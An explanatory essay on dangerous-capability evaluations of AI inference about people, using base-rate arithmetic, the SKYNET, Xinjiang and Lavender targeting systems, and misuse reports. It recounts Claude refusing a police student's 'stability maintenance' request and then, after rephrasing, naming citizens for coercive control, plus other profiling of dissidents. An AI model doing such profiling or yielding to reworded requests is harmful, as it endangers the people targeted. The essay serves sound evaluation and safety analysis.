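# Evaluating AI inference about people that is unreliable for each person but useful for choosing targets

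## Why a system that is usually wrong about individuals can still be dangerous

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests how much an AI system could help someone cause serious harm. AI developers and government institutes run these evaluations, and decisions about releasing a model depend partly on the results. The best-known ones concern weapons and hacking. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference with more than 100 participants, lists cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear knowledge among the capabilities to test for, along with psychological manipulation, autonomy and AI research itself. The list does not include working out hidden facts about people. Privacy appears elsewhere in the document, as one of the social effects to study in the field, along with labour and mental health.

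A system that is usually wrong about individuals can still meet the usual definitions of a dangerous capability. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls a capability dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm", and asks evaluators to measure how much closer the model brings a particular actor to a specified harmful outcome. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), sets its "High" threshold at capabilities that "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm". Both wordings require the model to make some harm easier to bring about, but neither requires it to be right most of the time.

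The labour needed to uncover information often protects people who have something to hide from a government or a stalker. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) argues that much of what protects people from intelligence agencies is "not secrecy so much as cost". The revealing data is already online, for sale, or in an agency's files, but analysts who can search and correlate it are expensive. If that is right, a system that shortens the list of candidates an analyst has to check weakens that protection, even when most of the candidates left on the list are wrong.

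Here, inference about people means deducing an attribute, identity or location from data that does not state it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, defines inference in similarly broad terms in its consultation draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, as "reaching a conclusion by deduction from evidence and reasoning". *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gives an example. Someone complains online about traffic at the Industrial Area roundabout, a mall that was crowded before the sunset prayer, and paying 28 for snacks and karak, a spiced tea. The message doesn't name a country, but these details point to Qatar.

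Researchers were guessing writers' traits from their text long before language models existed, but according to *Beyond PII* (2025), the models can do it more accurately and at scale. Anthropic tested whether models could match one person's accounts across platforms, sort people into targets of interest, close associates and background, and locate people from their photos or posts. Governments have already tried this kind of sorting. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) describes the Chinese government using Anthropic's model Claude to judge how politically sensitive people's posts were, and then to pick possible targets for coercive questioning or closer monitoring.

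### A population of one million

Such a system can be wrong about nearly everyone it picks and still be useful to whoever runs it. For example, suppose that 1,000 people in a population of 1,000,000 secretly belong to a banned organisation. These 1,000 are the targets, the people who really have the attribute the attacker is looking for. The attacker is anyone, including a state, who would use the inference to harm them. The prevalence, or share of the population who are targets, is 0.1%.

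An AI system reads what each person has posted and gives everyone a score that ranks them from most to least likely to be a target. The system is not very good. Scores of non-targets follow a normal curve, which is bell-shaped, and scores of targets follow a normal curve of the same width centred 1.19 standard deviations higher, so the two curves overlap heavily.

One common summary of that overlap is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen target has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-target. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The gap between two such scores is itself normal, with a mean of 1.19 and a standard deviation of √2, so the probability that the gap is positive is

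AUC = Φ(1.19 / √2) ≈ 0.80,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Four times out of five, in other words, the system ranks the pair correctly.

The attacker can investigate 1,000 people. This follow-up budget, written k, determines the threshold, the score above which the system flags a person. Flagging 1,000 people requires a threshold about 3.1 standard deviations above the non-target average. About 2.8% of targets score that high, or 28 people. Only about 0.1% of the 999,000 non-targets do, but that is still 972 people.

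| | Targets | Non-targets | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 28 | 972 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 972 | 998,028 | 999,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Precision, the share of flagged people who are targets, is 28 out of 1,000, or 2.8%. Recall, the share of targets whom the system flags, is also 28 out of 1,000, but only because the system happens to flag as many people as there are targets. The false positive rate, the share of non-targets whom the system flags, is 972 out of 999,000, or just under 0.1%.

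The system is wrong about 97% of the 1,000 people on its list, but the list still contains 28 targets, while 1,000 names drawn at random would be expected to contain one. An attacker using the list would therefore investigate about 36 people for each target found, instead of about 1,000. Real attackers usually have a better method than random selection, and the list's advantage over it depends on how well that method works.

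The figure of 28 is an average, and chance would move the actual count by about five in either direction. The figure also depends on assuming that scores follow two normal curves with the same spread. Real scores may not fit those curves in the extreme tail, where the whole list comes from, so a different system with the same AUC could put many more targets in its top 1,000, or hardly any.

### Why the familiar numbers mislead

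Precision looks like a property of the system, but prevalence does much of the work. Bayes' rule makes this explicit. With π for prevalence,

precision = (π × recall) / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false positive rate).

Now suppose an evaluator tests the same system, at the same threshold, on a convenient dataset in which half the people are targets. Recall and the false positive rate stay the same, but precision rises from about 3% in the population to about 97% in the test, only because targets make up a larger share of the people tested.

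The ROC curve also hides the problem. It plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to lax, and the AUC is the area under it. A strict threshold gives a point near the bottom left corner, while a threshold halfway between the two averages would catch 72% of the targets but flag about 276,000 people. The AUC covers all of these thresholds, including those too lax for any attacker to use. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) warns that ROC plots can mislead when non-targets greatly outnumber targets, because readers misinterpret specificity, the share of non-targets whom the system correctly leaves alone. In the example, specificity is 99.9%, which sounds as if the system almost never accuses the wrong person, but 972 of its 1,000 accusations are false.

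Overall accuracy, the share of people the system classifies correctly, is the worst measure of this danger. The system finds 28 members of the banned organisation, but it wrongly flags 972 people and misses 972 members. That is 1,944 errors in a million people, so its accuracy is about 99.8%. A system that flags nobody would find no members, yet its accuracy would be higher, at 99.9%, because it would make only 1,000 errors.

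This result holds beyond the particular threshold chosen. Flagging a person whose probability of being a target is p adds, on average, p correct classifications and removes 1 − p, a net change of 2p − 1, which is positive only if p is above one half. Flagging anyone who is more likely innocent than not therefore lowers expected accuracy, however far above average that person's risk may be. In the example, a person would need a score about 6.4 standard deviations above the non-target average to reach even odds. A population of a million would almost never contain such a person, so the most accurate policy is almost always to flag no one.

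Accuracy also differs little between the system and random selection. Flagging 1,000 people at random gives 1,998 errors on average, for an accuracy of 99.800%, against 99.806% for the system. The system finds 28 times as many targets, yet both accuracies round to 99.8%.

An evaluator could truthfully report that the system is 99.8% accurate, that it ranks four pairs in five correctly, that 97% of its flags are wrong, or that targets are 28 times as common on its list as in the population. The last two figures describe the same 1,000 people, but the first of them sounds reassuring and the second alarming. The evaluator therefore has to decide which number to report, and for which attacker.

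### One named person, or anyone the list yields

How dangerous such a system is depends on whether the attacker needs to find a specific person. An abusive former partner is looking for one particular woman. A security service trying to unmask the author of a particular anonymous account also needs one specific person, even though it does not yet have a name. But a security service that wants to break up an underground movement may be content with whichever members it can find first.

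Hackers differ in a similar way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on people who had used Claude for attacks, describes a Russian espionage operation that went after Ukrainian officials and makers of military drones, and criminals who took whatever a broad search turned up. One of the criminals downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and scanned them automatically for passwords and keys left in the code. This person cared about how many working keys the scan found, not about any single app or the failure rate.

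The system in the example is almost useless to an attacker of the first kind. If the person this attacker is after belongs to the organisation, there is a 97% chance that the list leaves them out. Absence from the list therefore lowers the probability of membership only slightly, from 0.100% to 0.097%. Presence on the list raises it to 2.8%, but the attacker would still most likely be going after someone who is not a member.

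A flag that is weak evidence about a stranger can be strong evidence about someone the attacker already has good reason to suspect. A target is about 29 times as likely as a non-target to score above the threshold and be flagged. If the attacker already put the chance that someone was a target at one in five, for reasons independent of the evidence the system used, a flag would raise that probability to about 88%. Such flags would be rare, because the system does not flag most targets.

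An attacker searching the whole population can ignore nearly all of this. Missing 972 targets leaves the attacker no worse off than having no list. The 972 innocent people take effort to check, and if the attacker doesn't check them, they may be the ones seriously harmed. The relevant measure is how many targets are among the k people the attacker has the resources to pursue, compared with how many there would have been without the list.

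Older standards for judging inference mostly concern individual cases. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Report on Statistical Disclosure Limitation Methodology* (2005), guidance for US statistical agencies that has since been replaced, distinguished three kinds of disclosure: identifying a person in released data, revealing a confidential fact about a person, and "inferential disclosure", where someone uses statistical patterns to deduce such a fact with high confidence, such as an income from a house price. It reported that some agencies did not worry about inferential disclosure in their tables and data files, because letting people draw inferences was a main purpose of publishing statistics and because inferences were "often poor predictors of individual data values". The first reason is a good one for an agency deciding what to publish. The second is no reason to dismiss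 the risk from an attacker who is searching a population, since the 28-fold list comes from predictions that are poor for every individual on it.

The EDPB's draft is more careful, but it runs into the same difficulty. It requires only enough confidence "in the circumstances at hand" to tell people apart and treat them differently, not certainty. In one example, someone infers salaries from a dataset about a large organisation's employees. The method works with real confidence for only one employee, and the person using it can only guess which one, so the EDPB concludes that the method is not effective enough to count. In another example, a bank learns from old loan records which kinds of borrower tend to default and applies the pattern to a new applicant. The records can still qualify as anonymous, because the prediction comes from a general pattern and not from the applicant's own data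 in the file.

Both conclusions make sense for the regulators' question of whether a dataset counts as personal data, but they transfer badly to a test of what an attacker could do. An attacker with the list of 1,000 names also cannot tell which 28 are right, and even the person at the top of the ranking has only about a one-in-seven chance of being a target. But this attacker has the budget to investigate all 1,000 people and will find the 28 by doing so.

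## How ranked lists of people are used to choose targets

In 2012 analysts at the US National Security Agency (NSA) drew up a list much like the 1,000 names in that example. They wanted to find couriers for al-Qaeda's leaders, so they scored about 55 million phones in Pakistan by how closely each one's movements and calls resembled those of a few known couriers. Their slides, *SKYNET*, show that the agency already had 21 of the 500 highest-scoring phones under surveillance, whereas a random 500 would have included 0.64 on average. Such phones were therefore about 33 times as common on the list as in the population, although the agency was not yet watching 96% of the phones on the list. The analysts concluded that they were "on the right track".

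### From data to action

An attacker using a ranked list collects data on a population, scores everyone in it, shortlists the highest-ranked people, checks them, and then acts against some of them. The action can range from closer surveillance to detention or killing. A second set of NSA slides, in The Intercept's *SKYNET*, shows the same order, with automated analysis of bulk phone records followed by "analytic triage", or sorting by human analysts.

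Leaks and press investigations give rough figures for three state systems of this kind. The SKYNET figures come from the NSA's own slides. The figures for the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a police system in the Chinese region of Xinjiang, come from secret bulletins that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) obtained. The figures for Lavender, an Israeli military system, come from unnamed officers who spoke to the magazine +972 and its partner Local Call. The AI Incident Database holds a copy of that investigation.

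| System | Population | Flagged | Public error figures | Official response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SKYNET, 2012 | About 55 million phones | Top 100 and top 500 examined | 0.008% false alarms at a threshold that misses half of known couriers | The NSA declined to answer questions |
| Xinjiang platform, one week in June 2017 | Residents of four prefectures | 24,412 people | None | China calls the papers fabricated |
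| Xinjiang platform, users of one phone app | 1,869,310 people | 40,557 people | None | The same |
| Lavender, first weeks of the Gaza war | Gaza, a little over 2 million people | Up to 37,000 people | Errors in about 10% of cases, according to the officers | Israel denies using AI to identify militants |

SKYNET's low false alarm rate rests on very little data. The analysts had only seven known couriers. They set aside one at a time, trained the program on the others, and checked how the one set aside scored against 100,000 random phones, which they assumed did not belong to couriers. At a threshold that caught half the couriers, the program at first flagged 0.18% of the random phones. When the analysts also trained it on phones from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier", the rate fell to 0.008%, or 8 phones in 100,000.

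Even these rates produce long lists when applied to the whole country. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* estimated about 99,000 false alarms at the higher rate, and the lower rate would still give about 4,400. At the lower rate, if Pakistan had 100 couriers left to find, the program would flag 50 of them, and about 99% of the phones it flagged would be false alarms.

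Outside experts doubted the rates. Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* reports that the statistician Patrick Ball called the NSA's methods "ridiculously optimistic" because of a flaw in how the agency trained the program. An expert quoted in SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people?* thought the algorithm was good but the training data was insufficient and unrepresentative.

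The count of phones already under surveillance is closer to what an attacker cares about, because it covers only the top of the list. The extra training data raised the number of such phones in the top 100 from one to six, which the NSA reported as an improvement from 7 to 46 times better than random. But a phone under surveillance doesn't necessarily belong to a courier. Some of those six phones may have belonged to people of interest for other reasons, and the other 94 may have included the unknown couriers the search was meant to find. If the NSA was also already watching some of the phones it took from the intelligence reports, the program had been trained on some of the phones that this measure counts as successes.

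A third measure, the mean reciprocal rank, got worse when the analysts added the new data, falling from 1/9.9 to 1/14. It averages one divided by each hidden courier's position in the ranking. Because the other two measures improved, an evaluator would have to know what the list was for to judge whether the new data made the program better.

The highest-scoring traveller between Peshawar and Lahore was Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who had interviewed Osama bin Laden several times. The Intercept's *U.S. Government Designated Prominent Al Jazeera Journalist as "Member of Al Qaeda"* (2015) reported that Zaidan "absolutely" denied belonging to Al Qaeda, and that the US government had apparently put him on a watch list before SKYNET flagged him. If his denial is true, this kind of false positive is to be expected, because a reporter who meets militants may travel and make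 calls much as their couriers do.

Zaidan later sued, believing that he was on a US list of people approved for killing or capture. The court was not persuaded that being in an intelligence database implied being on that list, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. District Court Holds U.S. Citizen Can Challenge His Inclusion* (2018). The NSA's slides describe an experiment with preliminary results and don't connect any score to a drone strike.

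In Xinjiang, officials acted quickly on lists from the Integrated Joint Operation Platform. The platform pools data from checkpoints, facial-recognition cameras, phones and other sources, and according to ICIJ it has flagged people for ordinary behavior such as praying daily or often using the back door of their home. ICIJ's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2019) records that the platform flagged 24,412 people in one week. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the official name for the internment camps, and put 706 in criminal detention. They placed another 2,096 under surveillance and listed 5,508 as impossible to detain for the time being.

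That means officials locked up 67% of the people on the list, but this figure does not measure precision, which requires evidence of who is a target that is independent of the list. Here "suspicious" meant little more than that the platform had flagged the person. Under the instructions in ICIJ's *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 20* (2019), local officials had three days to report on their checks of each of the 40,557 app users, and were to put anyone they could not clear into "concentrated training". Under Bulletin 14, officials also had to enter people they found unreliable into the platform for further monitoring, so one round's judgements became data for the next.

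China's government dismissed the papers as "pure fabrication and fake news". James Mulvenon, an expert in authenticating classified Chinese documents, told ICIJ that they matched every official template he had seen.

Lavender scores residents of Gaza on how likely they are to belong to an armed group, and officers reportedly set the score at which someone becomes subject to attack, according to Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024). Human Rights Watch believes that Lavender or a similar system uses positive-unlabelled learning, in which a program is trained on data about people the military already suspects and then looks for similar people among everyone else. Because nobody in such data is a confirmed non-member, the data alone cannot show how many people the program wrongly flags.

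Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), which excerpts the +972 investigation, reports that the 10% error figure refers to what the army itself regarded as errors. For 37,000 people, that would mean about 3,700 mistakes by the army's own definition of a militant. A looser definition would lower that number even if the same people were targeted. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a bombing, mostly to confirm that the person was male. At that pace, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, but would catch hardly any men who were not militants.

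Israel disputes most of this. According to The Washington Times (2024), its military said that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives" and that its information systems are only tools for analysts. Dawn's *US looking at report that Israel used AI to identify bombing targets* reports that the military also said its rules require analysts to verify each person independently. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) quotes the military's reply to The Guardian, which called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence.

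The denial is hard to reconcile with a February 2023 presentation, cited by Human Rights Watch, in which the head of AI at Israel's signals intelligence unit described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". The evidence on how carefully officers checked the tool's output consists of conflicting accounts from unnamed officers and the military. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the military's systems.

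A correct score can also lead to the wrong person. One of the officers said that when a suspect gave his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger, the army would bomb whoever now had it. According to Common Dreams, the officer blamed most of Lavender's mistakes on this. Officials in Xinjiang complained of unregistered phones, borrowed identity papers, and dead people whose documents others were still using. A test that checks only whether a model guessed the right attribute would miss these errors.

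### What people have asked Claude to do

Those three systems belonged to an intelligence agency, a regional security apparatus and an army, but some of the surveillance operations in Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report were much smaller. A Chinese office that gathered intelligence on religious groups had once needed many teams of analysts but now used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that AI was making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient but was not fundamentally changing whom governments target.

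One Iranian security unit used Claude for a search similar to the one in the earlier example. It analysed social connections across 155,216 tweets and named 39 opposition and diaspora accounts to monitor. (Anthropic's summary of the case describes "hundreds of thousands" of posts.) We can't calculate how much better than chance the 39 were without knowing how many accounts posted those tweets and how many really belonged to the opposition. The unit's parent organisation claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year, about 18 a day. Its files on people went into a shared system where each record had fields for beliefs and criminal history, and a tab marked "action".

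A commercial platform came closer to producing scores. Anthropic linked it to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance vendor. The user gave Claude about 25 social media posts at a time and asked for each author's location, political leaning and demographic group (one of six, including clerical, military and diaspora), with a confidence rating for each finding. A customer could use these ratings to rank people and set a threshold, but only if Claude was right more often when it gave higher ratings. Anthropic did not report whether it was. Anthropic banned the account while the platform was still in its pilot stage.

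In another operation, the score predicted how a person would respond to being approached. A user whom Anthropic believes was working in the interests of the Chinese government wanted informants with access to Uyghur units in the Syrian army. The user collected messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels, and had Claude look for people who were in financial trouble, separated from their families or losing faith in their cause. Claude also scored candidates for approachability. An evaluator can check a guess about where someone lives against their address, but can't check whether a stranger would agree to inform without someone asking them.

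In the case that went most directly from data to proposed action, a student at a Chinese police academy asked Claude for a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the Chinese government's term for suppressing unrest. Claude refused, but after the student rephrased the request, it named 10 private citizens for "control". It sorted them by what the police should do, such as stopping them from filing petitions, summoning them for coercive questioning or monitoring them closely. Because Claude chose the people and recommended the action in one answer, a test of its ranking alone would miss part of the help it gave.

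Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal, a member of a Russian-language hacking forum, who used Claude to analyse "stealer logs", the files that malware copies from infected computers. Claude categorised the websites each victim had visited, ranked the victim's interests by how often they visited each site, and built a profile of their behaviour. Anthropic calls this "victim prioritization", but the report describes a ranking of each victim's interests, not of the victims themselves. It also gives no count of the people the criminal went on to attack.

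Anthropic published no accuracy figures for any of these outputs. The capability tests it released in September 2026 measure accuracy only on test tasks, not in these operations. It could see what users asked and what Claude answered, but often not what the users did next. It found no evidence that anyone had used the S2T platform's later stages on real people, and it does not report what happened to the 39 accounts or the 10 citizens. The users kept using Claude, but this is weak evidence that the answers were good, since an office that owes its superiors a daily report may value a tool that produces it on time even if its answers are poor.

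The cases also don't show how common such misuse is, because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel ones it had found and sees only the use of its own service. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to write software for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards, but the finished platform runs on other models inside the country, so Anthropic's ban could not affect it. Klein told Axios that other users had switched to open models when Anthropic's safeguards hindered them.

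### What a test has to vary

The same system would get different results in these cases, most obviously because the populations differ. The NSA ranked 55 million phones from an entire country, while the operation in Syria started from chat groups its user had already chosen to monitor. Results also depend on who the non-targets are. The NSA's first, simpler method had error rates of 10–20% in early experiments, but did much worse when the analysts compared couriers only with phones that had stayed in Pakistan and Afghanistan. A test of whether a system can tell dissidents from random strangers would likewise overstate the system's accuracy if the real attacker has to tell them from journalists and academics who write about the same subjects.

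Prevalence depends on what the attacker is looking for. The phones of the seven known couriers were about one in 8 million of those the NSA scanned. Phones already under surveillance were about one in 800, going by the NSA's figure for random selection. Prevalence under these two definitions of a target differs by a factor of about 10,000, in nearly the same population. The NSA did not know the true number of couriers, which was above seven, so an evaluator imitating such a search has to try a range of prevalences.

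The number of people selected for follow-up, k, ranged from 10 in one police report to more than 24,000 in a week in Xinjiang. When the model that ranks people can also research them and write up the results, as in the Chinese religious affairs office, the attacker can follow up on people further down the list. An evaluator who limits k to the number of people human analysts could handle would then understate the danger.

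Checking the people on a list can matter as much as the ranking. If a careful check of the earlier list of 28 targets and 972 non-targets keeps 90% of the targets and clears 90% of the others, about 25 targets and 97 non-targets remain, and precision rises from 2.8% to about 21%. A check that only confirmed that each person was male would leave precision almost unchanged if both groups were mostly men. The test's assumptions therefore have to include the strength and cost of checking, because a weak system followed by a good check may find as many targets as a better system whose flags nobody examines.

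What happens to people an attacker is unsure about depends on how much error the attacker will tolerate. Someone recruiting informants presumably has to be selective, since approaching the wrong person could expose the operation. Officials in Xinjiang, by contrast, had orders to detain anyone they could not clear. When an attacker tolerates that much error, low precision does little to prevent the harm and mostly changes who suffers it.

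## What current evaluations of inference about people report

Anthropic's September 2026 evaluations imitate such searches more closely than the academic benchmarks do. Their results work well for comparing models but are harder to use for estimating the threat, which depends on how many targets a particular attacker would reach and how much checking that would take.

### Linking accounts and sorting people

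For the first test, Anthropic used a model to write the online traffic of two invented protest movements, one in Mexico City and one in Kolkata. The models under test read simulated posts and messages from WhatsApp, Telegram, Instagram and Facebook. They had to identify which accounts belonged to the same person and classify that person as a target of interest, a close associate of a target, or part of the background. Of the 200 tasks, 68 were easy, 68 medium and 64 hard, depending on factors such as the number of accounts and how little evidence linked them.

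Anthropic scored both jobs with F1, which combines precision and recall into one number. In account linking, precision is the share of a model's proposed links that are real, and recall is the share of real links that it finds. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the smaller of the two, so a model can't get a high F1 by proposing every possible link or only its most confident one. F1 equals 2T / (2T + false links + missed links), where T is the number of correct links, so false and missed links count equally.

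Few attackers would weigh false positives and missed targets equally. Suppose one model has 90% precision and 50% recall, and another has the reverse. Both have an F1 of 64%. Someone recruiting informants would probably want the first model, which is more precise, while the police in Xinjiang would reach more of their targets with the second. A weighted version of F1 can favour precision or recall, but the evaluator has to choose the weight with some attacker in mind.

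F1 can also make a useful system look worthless. The list of 1,000 names in the opening example has a precision and a recall of 2.8%, so its F1 is also 2.8%, even though targets are 28 times as common on the list as in the population. Even if half the people in the test were targets, F1 would be only 5.4%, because the system would still miss nearly all the targets.

Claude Mythos Preview scored highest on both linking accounts and sorting people. Anthropic compared each model's linking score with a theoretical maximum below 100%, since the simulated data does not contain enough evidence to link every account. This comparison is good practice because a middling F1 may be close to the best possible score. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that anyone can download and run, matched the leading models on easy and medium linking tasks but fell behind on the hard ones, where the data was noisier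 and the people were more careful. It sorted people about as well as Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 5.

When a model sorts people into targets, associates and background, its errors have different consequences. An investigator may still find an associate mislabeled as a target useful, but will miss a target mislabeled as background. An F1 score doesn't show which of these errors the model tends to make.

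Anthropic regards the scores as a comparison between models, because the simulated text was repetitive and unnatural. The tasks were also small. The median task contained about 37,000 words, equivalent to about 1,850 posts of 20 words each, while the Iranian unit described earlier had Claude analyse 155,216 tweets.

Linking accounts becomes less precise as their number grows, because the number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of accounts. Suppose everyone has two accounts, and a model finds every real link but also wrongly links one in 10,000 of the other pairs. Among 50 accounts there are 25 real links, and the model would usually add no false ones. Among 50,000 accounts there are 25,000 real links, but the model would add about 125,000 false ones, and precision would fall to about 17%. A high F1 on a small simulated movement is therefore weak evidence of how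 well a model would link accounts across a city.

Speed is a more useful measure of the threat. Mythos Preview took about 11 minutes to assess a median-length sample, which Anthropic estimates a human analyst would need 2.5 hours just to read. At that rate, one copy of the model running continuously could assess about 130 samples a day, while an analyst working eight hours could read about three. This comparison leaves out the time needed to check the model's conclusions, which could take longer than the reading with a large share of false links.

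### Locating people

Anthropic tested how well models infer location from photos by removing the geotags from 6,000 Flickr photos and asking models, without search tools, where each was taken. It reported the median distance between the guessed and true locations, and the share of photos placed within 1 km.

| Model | Median error | Within 1 km |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.0 km | 23.7% |
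| Claude Mythos 5 | 47.2 km | 23.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 385 km | 16.7% |

Kimi K3 placed 16.7% of photos within 1 km and Sonnet 5 placed 9.9%, although their median errors are equal. In a set of 6,000, that is about 1,000 photos for K3 and about 590 for Sonnet 5. Opus 5 has less than half K3's median error, but it placed only 1.3 percentage points more photos within 1 km, or about 80 more in a set of that size.

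The median error depends only on the guess in the middle of the ranking. If a model's median error is above 50 km, moving its best thousand guesses from 50 km away to the right street would not change the median. An attacker looking for whichever people are easiest to find would care about those guesses. The median may be a better measure of the risk from an attacker who only needs to know what country someone is in.

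The text test used GeoText, a public collection of 2010 tweets from users who had shared their location. Anthropic kept 1,697 users who had an identifiable home. It defined home as the centre of the small cluster of points from which a user sent the most messages. Six models read one week of each user's posts, with names replaced by codes, and could run searches through a restricted tool. Their median errors in locating the homes ranged from 20.1 km to 31.3 km. Always guessing New York City, where many of the users lived, gave a median error of 727 km.

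Anthropic takes the narrow range as a sign that the core abilities are now common across models. That may be true of finding the right metropolitan area, which roughly matches a 20 km error. The photo results give reason to doubt it at finer scales, because two models with the same median error on photos differed by a factor of 1.7 in how often they came within 1 km.

At least one of the six models placed 135 users, or 8%, within 1 km of home. Anthropic sorted these successes by what had given the person away:

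- 95 users (70%) had mentioned something like a student dormitory, a named venue or a street.
- 17 users (13%) had revealed it only through how they wrote and what they wrote about, such as dialect, transit lines and local sports teams.
- 23 users (17%) were mostly lucky guesses, where the model worked out the metropolitan area, answered with the centre of a city, and the user happened to live nearby.

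Without the lucky guesses, the figure falls to 112 users, or 6.6%.

Even that overstates what an attacker could do, because it pools the successes of six models. The best single model could have placed as few as 23 people (1.4%), if no two models succeeded with the same user, or all 135, if it found everyone the others found. Adding another model can't lower the pooled figure, even if that model guesses at random.

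An attacker doesn't know where these users live, so they can't tell which model happened to be right about each one. With one answer per user from each of six models, the 1,697 users yield 10,182 answers, most of them wrong. To use them, the attacker needs a confidence score for each answer, which is an estimate of how likely it is to be correct, comparable across users.

Suppose a model places 100 of the 1,697 users within 1 km, and the attacker can check only 100 locations. If the model's confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, its 100 highest-confidence answers will include about six correct ones. If every correct answer has higher confidence than every incorrect one, all 100 will be correct. The median error and the share of users placed within 1 km are the same in both cases, but the attacker finds about 17 times as many people in the second.

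Confidence scores might be useful here, because most of the users whom the models located had named a place, and a model can presumably rate a post about a dormitory as better evidence than a post about the weather. It could not identify its lucky guesses this way, because it would have given the same city centre for many users who live elsewhere. Running the model again wouldn't identify them either, since a model that always answers with the city centre will be right about the same few people every time. Anthropic describes the 135 users as "reliably placed" but doesn't explain how it judged reliability.

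A correct answer in this test can also leave an attacker with many people to search through. A circle with a radius of 1 km covers about 3.1 square kilometres, which would contain about 31,000 residents in a city with 10,000 people per square kilometre. The attacker would still need a name, a face or some other clue to find the right one.

However, measuring error by distance can understate how useful an answer is to an attacker. One user had posted a memorial to a grandmother that included her surname, and two models used it to search family records. They correctly identified the family's metropolitan area, but their answers were 87 to 95 km from the user's home. The test counts this as a large error, although an attacker who had identified someone's family might already have what they needed.

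GeoText has long been public, so the models could have seen the answers in training. Anthropic checked by giving them only the coded names of 185 users and asking for their locations. The median errors were 800 to 2,000 km, worse than the 677 km from always guessing New York for this group. This is decent evidence that the models had not memorised which code went with which place, but weaker evidence that they did not recognise the wording of old tweets, since the check left the tweets out. Anthropic ran a stronger test for the photos, using pictures from after the models' training data ended, and got a similar spread of results.

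The search restrictions probably lowered the results. A monitor rejected any query that contained a user's code or a passage copied from a post, and Anthropic expects models to locate people more accurately with unrestricted search and several rounds of work on each person. The 8% may therefore be too low for an attacker who ignores the test's rules, though it is too high as a measure of what one model could usefully deliver under them.

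Anthropic also states that "we do not measure uplift directly". Uplift is what an attacker gains from using the model. The account and text tests had no human analysts for comparison, and the photo test used existing results from players of an online geography game, who had looked at different images.

### Benchmarks that score guesses about attributes

Academic benchmarks mostly test whether a model can guess a person's traits. AIMS's *SynthPAI*, an entry in a Stanford lab's collection of benchmark results, covers 294 invented Reddit users and their 7,823 comments. Eighteen models tried to infer up to eight attributes for each user, such as age, birthplace, income and relationship status. For each attribute, a model gave a ranked list of guesses, which was graded 0, 0.5 or 1.

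An average of these grades is ambiguous. A model that is exactly right about half the users and wrong about the rest averages 0.5, and so does a model that earns half marks on everyone. The first model would be quite useful to an attacker looking for people from a particular town, while the second might be useless. AIMS has released the individual responses, so another evaluator could distinguish the two cases.

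SynthPAI also ranks only the guesses about a single user, for example nurse, then teacher, then clerk. An attacker needs to know whether the guess of "nurse" is more trustworthy for one user than for another. The NSA's list of phones ranked people against each other, and a model can get full marks on every user's list in a benchmark without showing that it can rank people this way.

*InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) examines a different danger, that an AI assistant will give away private information it has about its own user. For example, when booking a hotel room for a user with diabetes, the assistant asks for a fridge for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast, and the person reading the request can guess the condition. In the benchmark, a second model plays this recipient. It reads the incoming message and the assistant's reply, then makes up to three guesses about the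 user. The tests cover ten invented people, ten sensitive attributes and ten routine tasks.

When instructed to protect privacy, GPT-6.1-Sol never named the sensitive attribute outright. The recipient's first guess was still correct in 21.0% of cases, and one of its first three guesses was correct in 25.2%. These percentages measure how much the assistant leaks to one particular recipient, so an evaluator can't use them to judge how well GPT-6.1-Sol would infer things about other people.

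They also repeat the problem of counting a success if any attempt works. Huang and colleagues sampled five replies for each case, although a real hotel would normally see one, and counted a leak if the recipient guessed correctly from at least one of them. If each reply independently had a 5.6% chance of revealing the attribute, at least one of the five would reveal it about 25% of the time.

InferPriv corrects for lucky guesses, which simpler benchmarks often don't. It reruns each case without the sensitive facts in the assistant's memory, measures how often the recipient still guesses the attribute, and subtracts that rate from the original rate. The result is close to recall minus the false positive rate. This is a sensible way to isolate what the assistant leaked, but the difference alone does not determine precision.

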